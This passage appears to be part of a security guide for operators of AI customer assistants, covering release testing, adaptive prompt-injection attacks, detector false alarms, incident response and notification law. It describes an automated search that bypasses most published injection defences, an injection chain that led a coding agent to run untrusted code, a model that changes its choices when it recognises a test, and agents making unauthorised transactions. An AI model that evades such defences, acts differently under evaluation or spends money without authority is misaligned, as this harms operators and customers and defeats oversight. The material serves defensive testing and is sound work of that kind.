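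Customers lost access for a while. Binance's *Security Incident Update*, published within hours, announced that the company had suspended deposits and withdrawals and would cover all losses. According to Digital Journal's *Binance reveals hackers used fake job interviews, malicious code in $6-bn heist* (2026), it soon replaced 98% of the affected assets from its own funds, and the rest were little-traded currencies that are harder to buy. Constantin's *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (2026) reported that about $2.85 billion of the stolen assets had been frozen or intercepted by 3 November. If Binance keeps its promise, it will bear the loss of the remaining $3.45 billion or so instead of its customers, which few operators could afford to do.

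Binance rebuilt the AI tool and its access controls. On 28 November its co-chief executive Yi He said the company had loosened some staff permissions during the year's push to adopt AI, and would now limit people to the information their jobs require. EconoTimes' *Binance Tightens Employee Access After This Year’s AI Push* (2026) adds that three outside companies will audit its security. It isn't known whether the attackers used any of the loosened permissions.

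A permission list like the one for the customer assistant would have been a good way to find this weakness. The operator can test the list by logging in as an ordinary employee and trying to reach a colleague's machine through the tool. Even if the test finds a route, it can't rule out others, and the list goes out of date whenever someone connects the tool to another system. For that reason, the most dangerous actions, such as putting new code on the servers that move money, should need approval from a second person on a separate device.

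Segal also suggested telling staff in advance that they won't be punished for reporting that they ran a malicious file while job-hunting. An engineer who has just taken a secret interview on a work laptop has a strong reason to keep quiet.

### What suppliers can reach

A supplier of chat software usually needs some access to the operator's records, so the token that grants this access is valuable to attackers. In 2025, attackers stole tokens for the Drift chat product. The operator can't inspect the supplier's security very closely. A questionnaire or certificate describes the supplier's procedures on the day they were checked, and is little help in detecting that an engineer has since copied a token to a laptop.

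The operator controls how much the token can do. Suppose the invented shop's chat supplier holds a token that can read every customer's record and never expires. A thief who stole it could copy all one million records overnight. The shop could instead issue a token for each conversation that opens only that customer's record and expires after an hour. A thief with access to the supplier's systems for a whole day would then see at most about 17,000 records, or 1.7% of the total.

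This kind of limit doesn't reveal a theft, because a thief who stays within it looks like the supplier. It also stops the supplier from offering anything that depends on seeing all the records at once, such as a report on which customers complain most often. If the shop wants that report, it can compile it on its own servers and send the supplier only the totals.

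## Testing resistance before release

To find out how often attacks on the finished product work, testers attack a copy of it and count their successes. The operator can't learn this from a permission list or supplier checks. The result is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal under stated conditions. The rate means very little unless the operator sets those conditions before testing.

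### Setting up the test

1. Name the harmful outcome. "The assistant misbehaves" is too vague to count. "The shop refunds an order that doesn't qualify" is something the payment records can settle.
2. Copy the whole product, with the same model, system prompt and tools, and fill it with invented customers. A developer's test of the bare model can't reveal a badly written refund rule.
3. Decide what the attackers know and how long they have. A bored customer might spend ten minutes and know nothing. Someone who plans to sell the method might spend a month and know the design.
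4. Count successes from the records of what the product did. The assistant's own account of events is no substitute, and nor is another model's opinion.
5. Send ordinary requests through the same copy, because an assistant that refuses everyone would pass the rest of the test.
6. Repeat all this after every change of model, prompt or tool.

The invented customers should look real, without placeholder names such as Test Test, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Claude Mythos 5.2, a model that the AI company Anthropic released in November 2026. In 43% of its automated audits, Anthropic found internal signs that the model took the situation for a test and let this influence a choice. According to cheema, the company gives little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's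 behaviour, or in which direction.

### What 300 attempts can show

Suppose the invented shop's testers make 300 attempts to get an undeserved refund, and all of them fail. If the true success rate were 1%, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be 0.99^300, or about 5%, and at any higher rate it would be smaller. The shop can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%.

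If all n attack attempts fail, the upper limit on the success rate is roughly 3/n. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes 3,000 attempts without a success. A single success in 300 attempts raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

At $0.50 a conversation, 300 attempts cost the shop $150 and 3,000 cost $1,500. Thinking of 3,000 different attacks is the expensive part.

Because attackers can try again, even a low success rate per attempt can make a breach likely. At a rate of 1%, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

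### Why real attempts aren't independent

A test result looks more certain than it is when the attempts are not independent. If 300 attempts consist of ten ideas in 30 wordings each, and the wordings of an idea mostly fail together, the test is closer to ten attempts. Ten independent attempts with no successes only show, with 95% confidence, that the attack success rate is below about 26%.

Dependence between attempts can help or hurt an attacker. VentureBeat reports results for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, in a test where it operated a computer through a graphical interface. Without safeguards, a single attack attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one of 20 would succeed about 98% of the time, but the measured rate was only 78.6% even after 200 attempts. Presumably the attack succeeded quickly in some scenarios and kept failing in others,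 however often it was repeated.

An attacker who studies each failure can improve the next attempt, so an operator should record both the average success rate per attempt and the share of scenarios in which the attacker succeeds at least once within a stated number of tries.

### Attackers who adapt

Many developers have tested their defences against a fixed list of known attacks. This makes a defence look stronger than it is, because developers can tune it to the list, while real attackers can change their approach when an attack fails. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, measured the difference by attacking 12 published defences with methods adapted to each one. Some of the defences were against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks, in which users try to get forbidden content out of a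 model.

Their main method against prompt-injection defences was an automated search:

1. A language model proposes new attack texts, based on earlier attempts and what happened to them.
2. A program tries each text on the defended system.
3. Another model scores from 1 to 10 how close the attempt came.
4. The most promising attempts go back to the first model, for up to 800 queries.

For several other defences, the researchers trained the attacking model itself on the results. Against one, Data Sentinel, the model did badly at first, then found a few wordings that partly worked and quickly refined them.

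| How the defence works | Defence | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Adds wording that stresses the real task | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | 95% or more |
| Adds wording optimised against jailbreaks | RPO | 98% |
| Trains the model on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| Screens text with a separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | 90% or more |
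| Screens text with a separate detector | PIGuard | 71% |
| Relies on a check the attacker doesn't know about | Data Sentinel | Bypassed in every case |
| Relies on a check the attacker doesn't know about | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

Most of these defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. MetaSecAlign's, for example, was 2%. Nasr and colleagues used different tests and models for different defences, so the table isn't a ranking.

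The gap is just as wide for a model with no added defence. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks with planted instructions, the standard attack text never worked against OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, so an operator who tested only that text would have reported perfect resistance. The search succeeded in 75% of scenarios and typically needed 58 queries.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers some advantages. The search had access to each detector's confidence scores, which a shop's customers can't see, and the team deliberately set no tight limit on computing power. But keeping MELON's design secret protected it only a little, since the search still succeeded 76% of the time without that information.

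Nor were the detectors free. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the Protect AI detector cut the share of legitimate tasks completed from 74% to 39%. If the invented shop's assistant lost the same proportion of its conversations to staff, the extra cost would be about $1.2 million a month, more than half of what the assistant saves. (Better tuning might reduce this, though perhaps at the price of letting more attacks through.)

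### The human contest

Nasr and colleagues also ran a public competition with more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Participants wrote text for a simulated agent to find, watched how the agent responded, and tried again. The shortest successful text on each challenge earned $200.

At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. This comparison favours the humans because many people attacked each scenario and the search had a single run. The best individual who tried all 29 succeeded in 75%, and two others did worse than the search.

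Most submissions failed. Against GPT-5 Mini with Prompt Sandwiching, for instance, only 0.2% to 0.3% worked. But a skilled minority could get through, so an operator who looked only at the average could wrongly conclude that the assistant was safe.

### What has held up better

Nasr and colleagues left out "plan-then-execute" defences because their attack was bound to fail against them in most of the scenarios. These systems choose their actions from the user's request before reading anything a stranger wrote. CaMeL, the design by Debenedetti and colleagues that David C cites, is one of them. Like separating reading from acting, this approach limits what the assistant can do, because many tasks can't be planned in advance.

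*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA, several universities and elsewhere, recommends enforcing security rules in the system around the model because making the model more robust is not enough.

Developers have nevertheless produced more robust models. Nasr and colleagues had noted that training against a fixed set of attacks fails, but that training against an attacker that keeps improving has made image classifiers somewhat resistant, at least to the kinds of attack used in training. OpenAI now takes a similar approach with language models, training them against GPT-Red, a program that generates attacks automatically.

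### How current models do

Developers publish such results in system cards, which are reports on a model's abilities and safety tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results from internal tests and from a test by Gray Swan, a company that runs public attack contests. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* summarises Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 5, and Digital Applied (2026) does the same for Claude Fable 5. The table adds VentureBeat's figures for the older Opus 4.6.

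| Model and test | Attempts | Safeguards | Success rate | Earlier model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, planted text from GPT-Red | Average per query | Unclear | 0.21% | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Gray Swan | 15 | On | 8.5% | 27.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan | 15 | Unclear | 2.0% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5, 129 browser scenarios | Unclear | Unclear | 0% | – |
| Claude Fable 5, coding | 200 per scenario | Unclear | 0.41% | 2.09% |
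| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 200 | Off | 78.6% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 200 | On | 57.1% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6, restricted coding | 200 | Off | 0% | – |

Comparisons with an earlier model in the same row are fairly reliable, and they show a large improvement. Comparisons between rows are mostly unreliable because the setting can greatly affect the result. Opus 4.6, for example, went from 0% in one setting to 78.6% in another. The two Gray Swan results may have involved different sets of attacks or different safeguards, so 2.0% against 8.5% doesn't establish that Opus 5 is four times as resistant as Astra.

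The 0.41% figure for Fable 5 could be either the average success rate per attempt or the share of scenarios in which an attack succeeded within 200 tries. The second would be a far better result, because at 0.41% per attempt, 200 independent tries would succeed at least once about 56% of the time.

Astra's 0.21% measures resistance to the same family of attacks that OpenAI used to train it. The Gray Swan test is more of an outside check, but its 1,810 attacks came from contests held earlier in 2026, so people devising new attacks against Astra might find more that work. OpenAI has also retired two older tests because recent models pass them almost perfectly. Old attacks are still useful for checking that a change hasn't reintroduced a vulnerability.

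OpenAI reports that Astra resisted direct injection 99.99% of the time. This is encouraging for a shop whose customers type to the assistant, but no system card covers customers who lie without injecting instructions, for example by falsely claiming that a parcel arrived broken.

Models also spend money wrongly without an attacker. OpenAI gave its models office tasks with deliberately confusing instructions and permissions. Astra made unauthorised transactions in 6.8% of the relevant tests, and in 4.3% with instructions on when to ask for approval. For its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, the rates were 38.0% and 7.4%. Those instructions are easy to add and worth including, but they leave too many errors to be the only control on refunds.

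Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test, without the extra safeguards that Anthropic uses in production. But Opus 5.5 also refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. An upgrade can make a model better at resisting instructions planted by a third party but worse at refusing malicious requests from the user.

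### Outside testers and bug bounties

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report security flaws. Internal testers tend to attack the assistant as its designers imagine it. Outsiders don't share the designers' assumptions and often find flaws in the connections between systems, as De Ceukelaire did with chatbots and the email and phone systems around them.

Outsiders can also spend days on a single attack route. veganmosfet (2026), in *The Prompt Injection Quest to RCE with Fable-5 in Claude Code*, asked Anthropic's coding agent to summarise a nearly empty software project. Planted text gradually led the agent away from that task until it ran untrusted code without asking. In ten runs, the agent inspected the code carefully and refused twice, and safety classifiers triggered in four, which leaves perhaps four clean successes. With so few runs, the true rate could be from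 about 12% to 74%, but even the bottom of that range is far above 0.41%. The two figures are compatible because the lower one comes from a broad set of scenarios, while this one comes from a single route that a determined person had already found.

Some outside reports are wrong. SecurityWeek reported that when a researcher claimed to have extracted dangerous material from Fable 5, Anthropic replied that some of the examples hadn't come from the model and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. An operator should therefore ask for the full conversation and reproduce the result before paying for a report. Reproducing it may take several tries.

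Testing costs little compared with what the shop saves. Nasr and colleagues' prizes totalled $500 per challenge, excluding platform and staff costs. Several companies together paid De Ceukelaire about $50,000 in rewards. If the invented shop paid ten rewards of $2,000 and spent $8,000 on sorting 100 reports (all invented figures), the total would be $28,000, a little over 1% of what the assistant saves in a month.

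### The invented shop's release decision

The shop needs a different standard for each outcome, because the losses differ so much.

The shop can accept a success rate of up to 5% for attacks that produce a wrong answer. Suppose each wrong answer costs $20 to put right, another invented figure. At that rate, the shop's 50 attacks a month would cost $50, and 5,000 attacks would cost $5,000. A test with at most 8 successes in 300 varied attempts would support that limit. The limit applies to customers who trick the assistant into giving them wrong information. Text planted in a review can misinform thousands of other people, so the assistant's resistance to it should meet the standard for refunds.

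For a $200 refund, the limit on the attack success rate is 1%, which means no successes in 300 test attempts. At that rate, 50 attacks a month would cost $100 and 5,000 would cost $10,000. Those estimates fail if someone finds a wording that works every time, so refund limits per customer and per day must be working before release. The shop should also send a customer to a person after three refund requests on the same order. That cuts a persistent attacker's chance of success from 63% over 100 tries to about 3% over three, though some honest customers who explain themselves badly will also be sent to a person.

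If an attack succeeds in the refund test, the testers fix the cause and start again with new attacks. Rerunning the test until no attack succeeds would defeat its purpose. If the true attack success rate is 1%, the assistant passes any one run about 5% of the time and has a roughly even chance of passing at least once in 14 runs.

For account changes, the shop can't realistically show that the attack success rate is low enough. Even if 3,000 test attacks all fail, the true rate might be close to 0.1%, and at that rate an attacker with 1,000 independent tries has a 63% chance of taking over an account. The shop should assume that the attacker controls the model completely and test the code instead. The testers replace the model with a script that requests every forbidden change, using a wrong passcode, an expired one and another customer's. They repeat this through the app and the phone line,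 and they also try to persuade staff to make the changes.

| Outcome (invented shop) | Acceptable success rate | Required before release |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer to the attacker | Below 5% | At most 8 successes in 300 varied attempts |
| Undeserved refund of up to $200 | Below 1% | No success in 300 varied attempts, with limits in code |
| Change to someone else's account | None, even with full control of the model | The code refuses every forbidden request |

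If the assistant passes the tests for answers and refunds but the code allows even one forbidden account change, the shop can still release the assistant without permission to change accounts. Until the code is fixed, customers who need to change their email address would have to talk to a person, which would cost the shop $5 a conversation.

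## Detecting manipulation in operation and stopping it

An assistant that passes its release tests may still fail against one attack in every few hundred, and those tests can't cover attack methods invented later. The operator therefore needs ways to detect attacks on the live product and a plan for responding in the hours that follow.

### What there is to watch

A detector is a program or model that flags inputs, outputs or actions as likely attacks. An operator can put detectors at several points in the product and also look for signs of trouble across the business.

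| What the operator watches | What it can reveal | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming text, such as messages, reviews and emails | Wording typical of an injection | New or innocent-looking wording |
| The assistant's answers | Unapproved links, card numbers, prices that aren't in the catalogue | False statements that look ordinary |
| Proposed actions | A refund to a new card, a reset link to an unknown address | Harm done by words alone |
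| Answers to planted test questions | A change that affects every customer, such as an altered system prompt | An attack inside one conversation |
| Statistics on the component's behaviour | A sudden jump in refunds or refusals | Small or gradual attacks |
| Losses, account lockouts and complaints | Harm by routes that nobody foresaw | Harm that customers don't notice |

Checks on text, answers and actions can stop an attack before it does damage, while test questions, statistics and complaints only reveal an attack that has already begun.

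### Detectors that read text

The usual detector for prompt injection is a small classifier that scores each piece of text before the assistant reads it. It is cheap, and the operator can add it without changing the assistant.

Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested 15 of these classifiers on the kind of text an assistant fetches while it works. Liu ran the correct look-ups for simulated office tasks and simulated retail and airline customer-service tasks, with no attacker or language model involved. Everything the look-ups returned was therefore harmless, so any flag was a false alarm.

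The false positive rate, the share of harmless cases that a detector wrongly flags, ranged from zero to over 90%. One detector, PIGuard, gave its highest possible score to a message confirming that a password had changed. Another, ProtectAI v2, flagged 30% of the harmless results in the office tasks. Because most tasks need several look-ups, those flags would have interrupted 69% of them.

Liu then set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts, and measured how many planted instructions it caught:

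| Detector | Emails, tables and code | Office tasks | Retail tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% |
| Wolf Defender | 3.5% | 73.8% | 90.8% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100% |

PIGuard's training data explains its odd results. The data included 1,116 examples from the same collection of emails, tables and code that Liu used for the first column. It also included most of the attack sentences in the retail test, but as short prompts rather than inside product records. In the retail test, PIGuard caught these sentences no more often than ones it hadn't been trained on. So these detectors seem to learn what a whole document containing an attack looks like, more than the attack itself.

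An operator who picks a detector by its published score could easily choose PIGuard and catch almost no attacks. A better test, which Liu used, is to run the product's normal look-ups on a copy and count the false alarms, then plant attacks in the same records and count how many the detector catches. The catch rates above are upper bounds, because Liu used fixed attack texts and a real attacker can adapt to the detector.

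Long documents cause a further problem. Some detectors split a document into short stretches, called windows, and flag the whole document if any window looks suspicious. If each of N windows has a false positive rate of p, the rate for the document is

1 − (1 − p)^N

*Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) works this out for a 2,000-word document with 402 windows. A rate of 1% per window becomes 98% for the document. To bring the document's rate down to 1%, each window could raise a false alarm only about once in 40,000 times. (With a new window roughly every five words, neighbouring windows probably overlap and go wrong together, so the true figure may be less dreadful than 98%.)

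### The base-rate problem

Attacks are rare, and this makes even an accurate detector hard to use. Suppose the invented shop screens all 500,000 conversations a month with a detector that catches 90% of attacks and has a 1% false positive rate. It flags 45 of the 50 attacks. It also flags about 5,000 of the 499,950 harmless conversations. The share of flags that are real is

45 / (45 + 5,000) ≈ 0.9%

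or about one in 112. An employee who checks the flags will read more than a hundred innocent conversations for each attack, and may well start dismissing them out of habit. If the shop blocks every flagged conversation instead, it turns away 5,000 customers to stop 45 attackers.

For this reason *PromptShield* (2025), which presents a detector of this type, puts a low false positive rate ahead of catching every attack. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) calculates that with 999 harmless inputs for each attack, only 7.0% of one detector's flags and 3.8% of another's would be real attacks, even though both detectors did extremely well on standard tests. Attacks on the shop are a tenth as common, so both figures would fall below 1%.

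The false alarms also affect customers whom the shop should be especially careful not to block. The better of those two detectors flagged about a third of the harmless texts on security-related subjects that Shire and Kim took from public collections. In a simpler detector whose workings they could inspect, words such as "disregard" and "instructions" raised the score. A customer who writes "please disregard my last message, someone has got into my account" might set off such a detector.

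Shire and Kim tried to reduce false alarms by retraining the better detector with 419 extra harmless examples they had constructed. The false alarm rate fell from 48% to 0.1% on similar constructed text, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on text from the public collections. A shop that tests its detector on examples its staff made up could therefore wrongly conclude that it had solved the problem, so old customer conversations make a much better test.

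For half the flags to be real, the shop would need a detector with a false positive rate of about 0.009%, or one harmless conversation in 11,000. Published tests are too small to establish this. Wolf Defender raised no false alarms on Liu's 1,533 harmless retail and airline results, but by the 3/n rule its true rate could still be as high as 0.2%, which would mean 1,000 false alarms a month for the shop. Showing a rate below 0.01% takes about 30,000 harmless conversations without a false alarm. The shop could run this test on two days of its own traffic, and someone would only have to read the conversations that the detector flags.

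### Checking actions instead of words

Now suppose the shop checks only what the assistant proposes to do, and that this check wrongly flags 0.01% of harmless conversations. If it still catches 45 attacks, it also flags about 50 harmless conversations, so nearly half the flags (45 of about 95) are attacks. One person could review that many in a day or two.

Such a low rate is more plausible for actions than for words. An attacker can phrase a request in endless ways, but to get money, they need the assistant to issue a refund. Code can check whether the refund is going to the card that paid for the order and whether the order has already been refunded, and rephrasing the request doesn't change the results.

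Checking actions also produces fewer false alarms than checking conversations, because there are fewer actions. If the assistant issues 10,000 refunds a month, a check with a 1% false positive rate wrongly flags about 100 of them, whereas a check on conversations with the same rate wrongly flags 5,000. About 31% of the refund check's flags would be correct.

Those advantages shrink when the check is itself a model. The monitor that Pallakonda and colleagues tested on their backdoored agents wrongly flagged 1.73% of harmless actions. At that rate, it would wrongly flag 173 of the shop's refunds.

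The most useful detection rules describe something that should never happen. Instagram's recovery system should never have sent a reset link to an address that wasn't on the account. A separate program that compared each address in the log of sent links with the account record could have raised an alarm at the first takeover, with hardly any false alarms. The program would have to be separate because the check inside the recovery system was the part that failed.

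A 90% catch rate is probably too high an estimate for checks on actions. A customer who lies about a broken parcel and gets $150 back on the original card breaks none of the rules above. An assistant that passes on a phishing message doesn't break them either, because the harm is in its answer, not in an action. Code can catch some bad answers by removing links and phone numbers that aren't on the company's own list, but it can't check whether advice is true.

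### Test questions and drift

The shop can question its own assistant to find corruption that affects everyone. A program poses as a customer and asks questions the shop already knows the answers to, such as how long the returns period is, what the support phone number is, and whether the assistant will change an email address without a passcode. Suppose it asks 20 such questions an hour, and someone has altered the system prompt so that one answer in ten is wrong. The chance of at least one wrong answer within the hour is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%.

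The program should compare only the facts in each answer, since the wording varies. It won't detect a backdoor whose trigger isn't in the questions, or an injection in a single customer's conversation. A decoy record can help catch such an injection. The shop invents a customer whom no legitimate request would concern, and raises an alarm if the assistant looks that customer up.

Drift is a gradual or sudden change in the statistics of a component's behaviour. With 10,000 refunds a month, the shop issues about 333 a day. If customers request them independently, the daily count typically varies by about 18 (the square root of 333). Fifty attacks a month add fewer than two refunds a day, too few to notice on a chart. If the method spreads and successful attacks reach 5,000 a month, they add 167 refunds a day, about nine times the usual variation, and the increase is visible on the first day.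 Real refunds also rise after sales and holidays, so the alarm needs a higher threshold than one based on this calculation alone.

The same approach works for components that don't hold conversations. A fraud classifier might suddenly approve more orders from one district, or one seller's share of the top search results might double overnight. The shop should compare current figures with those from a fixed earlier period as well as last week's. Otherwise, a patient attacker can shift the average a little each week without setting off the alarm.

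Complaints arrive late, but they reveal harm that no detection rule anticipated. They are useful only if they reach a person. If the assistant handles complaints about itself, an attacker who controls the assistant can block them.

### How long attacks went unnoticed

| Incident | How long it lasted | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram takeovers, 2026 | About 44 days before Meta switched off the tool | Unclear |
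| Binance theft, 2026 | 9 days from the break-in to the AI tool until the theft | Apparently nobody before the money moved |
| Grok's praise of Hitler, 2025 | 16 hours | Users, who could read the posts |
| Fake number for a cruise shuttle | Overnight | The customer, from his card account |
| Cline's tampered release, 2026 | 14 minutes until the first alert, nearly 8 hours until withdrawal | An outside monitoring service |

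The table can include only attacks that somebody eventually noticed, so it probably makes detection look faster than it is.

In the Instagram case, Meta says it discovered the problem on 31 May, while *this week in security* credits 404 Media and TechCrunch with the first reports. It isn't public whether Meta first learned of the problem from its own monitoring, a journalist's question or a victim's complaint. By then attackers had circulated a video of the method and defaced well-known accounts, so the company had many chances to hear about it from outside.

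The upper limit of 20,225 accounts averages about 460 a day. On a service of Instagram's size, a chart of daily password resets might never have shown those among the ordinary ones. In Cline's case, the monitoring service detected the problem because it was checking specifically for releases without the usual provenance record.

Researchers found many of the flaws in assistants such as Copilot and Agentforce before any known attack. An operator benefits from this only if researchers have an address to report flaws to and someone reads the reports.

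Stopping manipulation quickly saves a lot of money once a method spreads. If 5,000 attacks a month each took $200 from the invented shop, it would lose about $33,000 a day. It would lose $1.5 million in 44 days, unless the daily refund limit stopped the attackers first.

### What to do, in order

1. Withdraw the permission, or switch the component off. If the shop knows that only refunds are under attack, it can turn off the refund tool and leave the rest running. Sending every refund to a person costs about $1,700 a day, compared with $75,000 for replacing the whole assistant. This needs a separate switch for each permission, and the person on duty at night needs the authority to use it. If nobody knows which permission is involved, the whole component should go off.

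2. Revoke links and tokens. A password-reset link or a stolen login session keeps working after the assistant is off. Meta cancelled its outstanding reset links on the day it switched off the tool. The shop should also replace any tokens that the assistant or its supplier held.

3. Restore known-good instructions, models and data. Before overwriting anything, save a copy of the corrupted version, because it may be the only evidence of what the attacker changed. The restored version has to predate the attack, which may mean going back further than last night's backup. An assistant's stored memories and the documents it retrieves need the same treatment, since a clean system prompt doesn't remove a poisoned note.

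4. Preserve the logs. Investigators need the conversations, the text that the assistant fetched, each action with its details, and the versions of the model and prompt in use. Automatic deletion is the main danger. If the shop keeps logs for 30 days and discovers an attack that began 44 days ago, the first two weeks have already gone.

5. Identify the affected customers. It is safer to search the logs for the harmful action than for the attacker's wording, because other attackers may have used different words. The first list will include some innocent cases. For the same reason, Meta described its own count as an upper bound.

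6. Tell them what happened and what they should do, in a channel that they can verify. Customers who have just heard about an attack are easy targets for fake warnings, so the message should send them to the company's own app or website and not ask them to reply with personal details.

7. Relaunch on conditions that the company wrote down beforehand. For the shop's refund tool these might be that the code refuses every forbidden request, that 300 fresh attack attempts fail, and that the refund limit stays at $50 for the first two weeks. Someone other than the team that wants the tool back should confirm that it meets them.

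Steps 3 and 4 can run at the same time if there are enough people, but the team has to revoke the assistant's permission to pay refunds first so that the business doesn't keep losing money while it investigates.

### Why it is hard to verify a fix to the model

When the fault is in code, the operator can verify the repair quite thoroughly. Suppose the corrected program sends a reset link only if the address matches the one on file. An engineer can read the comparison and see that it treats every wrong address the same way, regardless of how the request is worded. Testing a few wrong addresses therefore gives evidence about all of them. The engineer still has to check the other routes into the same code.

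To fix a model, the supplier trains it on examples of the attack, or the operator adds a sentence to the system prompt. Either change makes the bad behaviour less likely, but nobody can confirm by reading the model's parameters that it will now refuse every version of the request. The operator can only test some versions and count how many still work.

Testing a fix takes many attempts, even with the original attack text. If the attack still works 2% of the time, there is about a 36% chance that 50 attempts will all fail and the operator will believe the problem has gone. New wordings need testing too, as they did before release. The fix may also change the model's behaviour elsewhere, and a later update from the supplier can undo the fix.

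So a fix to the model is worth having, but the reason for giving a permission back should be a check in code.

### Whom the operator must notify

Five sets of rules matter most to an operator with customers in the United States or the European Union. This is how they stood in December 2026:

| Rule | Who reports | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| US state breach laws | Companies that hold residents' personal information | Varies, for example 30 days in Maine |
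| SEC rule, Item 1.05 | Companies that report to the US securities regulator | Four business days after deciding that the incident is material |
| GDPR | The company that decides how and why to use the personal data | 72 hours to the regulator where feasible, and without undue delay to people at high risk |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers of hardware and software products | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for a notification, then a final report |
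| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | 15 days, or less in the gravest cases |

All US states have breach laws, which generally apply when someone obtains listed kinds of personal information without permission. The lists usually include social security numbers and bank details, and in many states a username with its password. A company doesn't need to be certain what the attacker read before it reports a breach. Meta told Nebraska's attorney general about the Instagram takeovers within five days, and said it didn't know what personal information, if any, the attackers had accessed.

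Jenner & Block's *SEC Adopts Rules on Cybersecurity Risk Management, Strategy, Governance and Incident Disclosure* explains that the SEC's four days, by contrast, begin when the company decides that an incident is material, meaning important to investors, not when it discovers the incident. The company can't postpone that decision unreasonably. The rule may not last. Gharia (2026), in *Cybersecurity-Focused Regulation S-K Joint Trades Comment Letter*, reports that five financial trade associations asked the SEC in April to repeal it. But it appears to be still in force, since none of the SEC proposals that Haughey (2026) listed in *Securities Alert* on 1 September would repeal it, although he expects a broader revision of disclosure rules later.

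Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, a company needn't tell the regulator about a breach that is unlikely to put anyone at risk. A supplier that processes the data must tell the operator about a breach without undue delay. On 21 October, the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' negotiating position on changes to these rules. According to Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026), the member states want to lengthen deadlines and reconsider which breaches companies must report. Negotiations with the European Parliament were still to come, so the 72-hour deadline for notifying the regulator still applied.

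The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, more than a year before most of the Act, and cover products already on sale. Manufacturers must send a warning within 24 hours about any severe incident or actively exploited vulnerability. The 24 hours start once an initial assessment has made the manufacturer reasonably certain of the incident or exploitation, so a company that reaches that point on Friday evening has until Saturday evening. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, the final report is due 14 days after a fix is available for a vulnerability, and within a month for a severe incident. Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) adds that manufacturers must inform affected users and risk fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

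Providers will have very little to report under Article 73 of the AI Act until the rules that classify systems as high-risk take effect. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date for the reporting duty, with shorter deadlines of ten days after a death and two days for the most widespread incidents. But the duty applies only to high-risk systems, and amendments in July postponed the classification rules. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as employment and access to essential services, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

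Most customer-facing assistants will stay outside the Act's high-risk rules even then. Under one of the July amendments, published on EUR-Lex, AI used only for user assistance or service efficiency doesn't count as a safety component of a product if safety isn't at stake. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring but excludes financial fraud detection and face checks that only confirm someone's claimed identity.

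Some industries have their own rules. In the EU, separate laws for banks and online marketplaces take account of disruption and financial loss as well as data. In the US, a reporting rule for critical infrastructure was still awaiting White House review on 10 November, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026).

### Attacks that leak nothing

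Suppose attackers get the invented shop's assistant to issue 5,000 undeserved refunds without seeing any other customer's data. The shop loses $1 million. State breach laws don't apply, because nobody obtained personal information, and the GDPR probably doesn't either. The AI Act doesn't cover the assistant. If the shop's shares trade in the US, the SEC rule could apply, because its definition of an incident includes damage to a system's integrity. But it would apply only if the $1 million loss mattered to investors, which it wouldn't for a large retailer.

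How the Cyber Resilience Act applies is harder to judge. It covers products, which may include a shopping app on a phone but generally not an assistant that customers reach only through a website. TechTarget describes severe incidents as ones that compromise sensitive data or introduce or run malicious code in a product. The Act's own definition also covers incidents that affect a product's ability to protect important functions, which might include a refund tool. It is also unclear whether a model's general weakness to prompt injection counts as a vulnerability that a manufacturer must report each time someone exploits it.

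A manipulated ranking, or an assistant that gives thousands of customers false advice, can fall outside all five sets of rules even though customers lose money. Those customers may then never find out unless the operator chooses to tell them.

A small change in the facts can make an attack a breach under the GDPR, whose definition covers unlawful alteration and loss of personal data as well as disclosure. If the attackers use the assistant to change customers' email addresses, that is a breach even if they never access an account, and the 72-hour deadline for notifying the regulator starts when the shop becomes aware of it.

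If no personal data leaked, a supplier may also have no legal duty to tell shops that someone has corrupted the model or chat software it provides. A shop can close this gap by requiring in the contract notice within 24 hours of any unauthorised change to the model, its instructions or its code.

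## Judging the effect on customers' trust

After an attack, the operator will want to know whether customers still trust the product. Trust can mean at least four different things here:

- Stated confidence is how reliable customers say the assistant is, for instance on a scale from 1 to 5.
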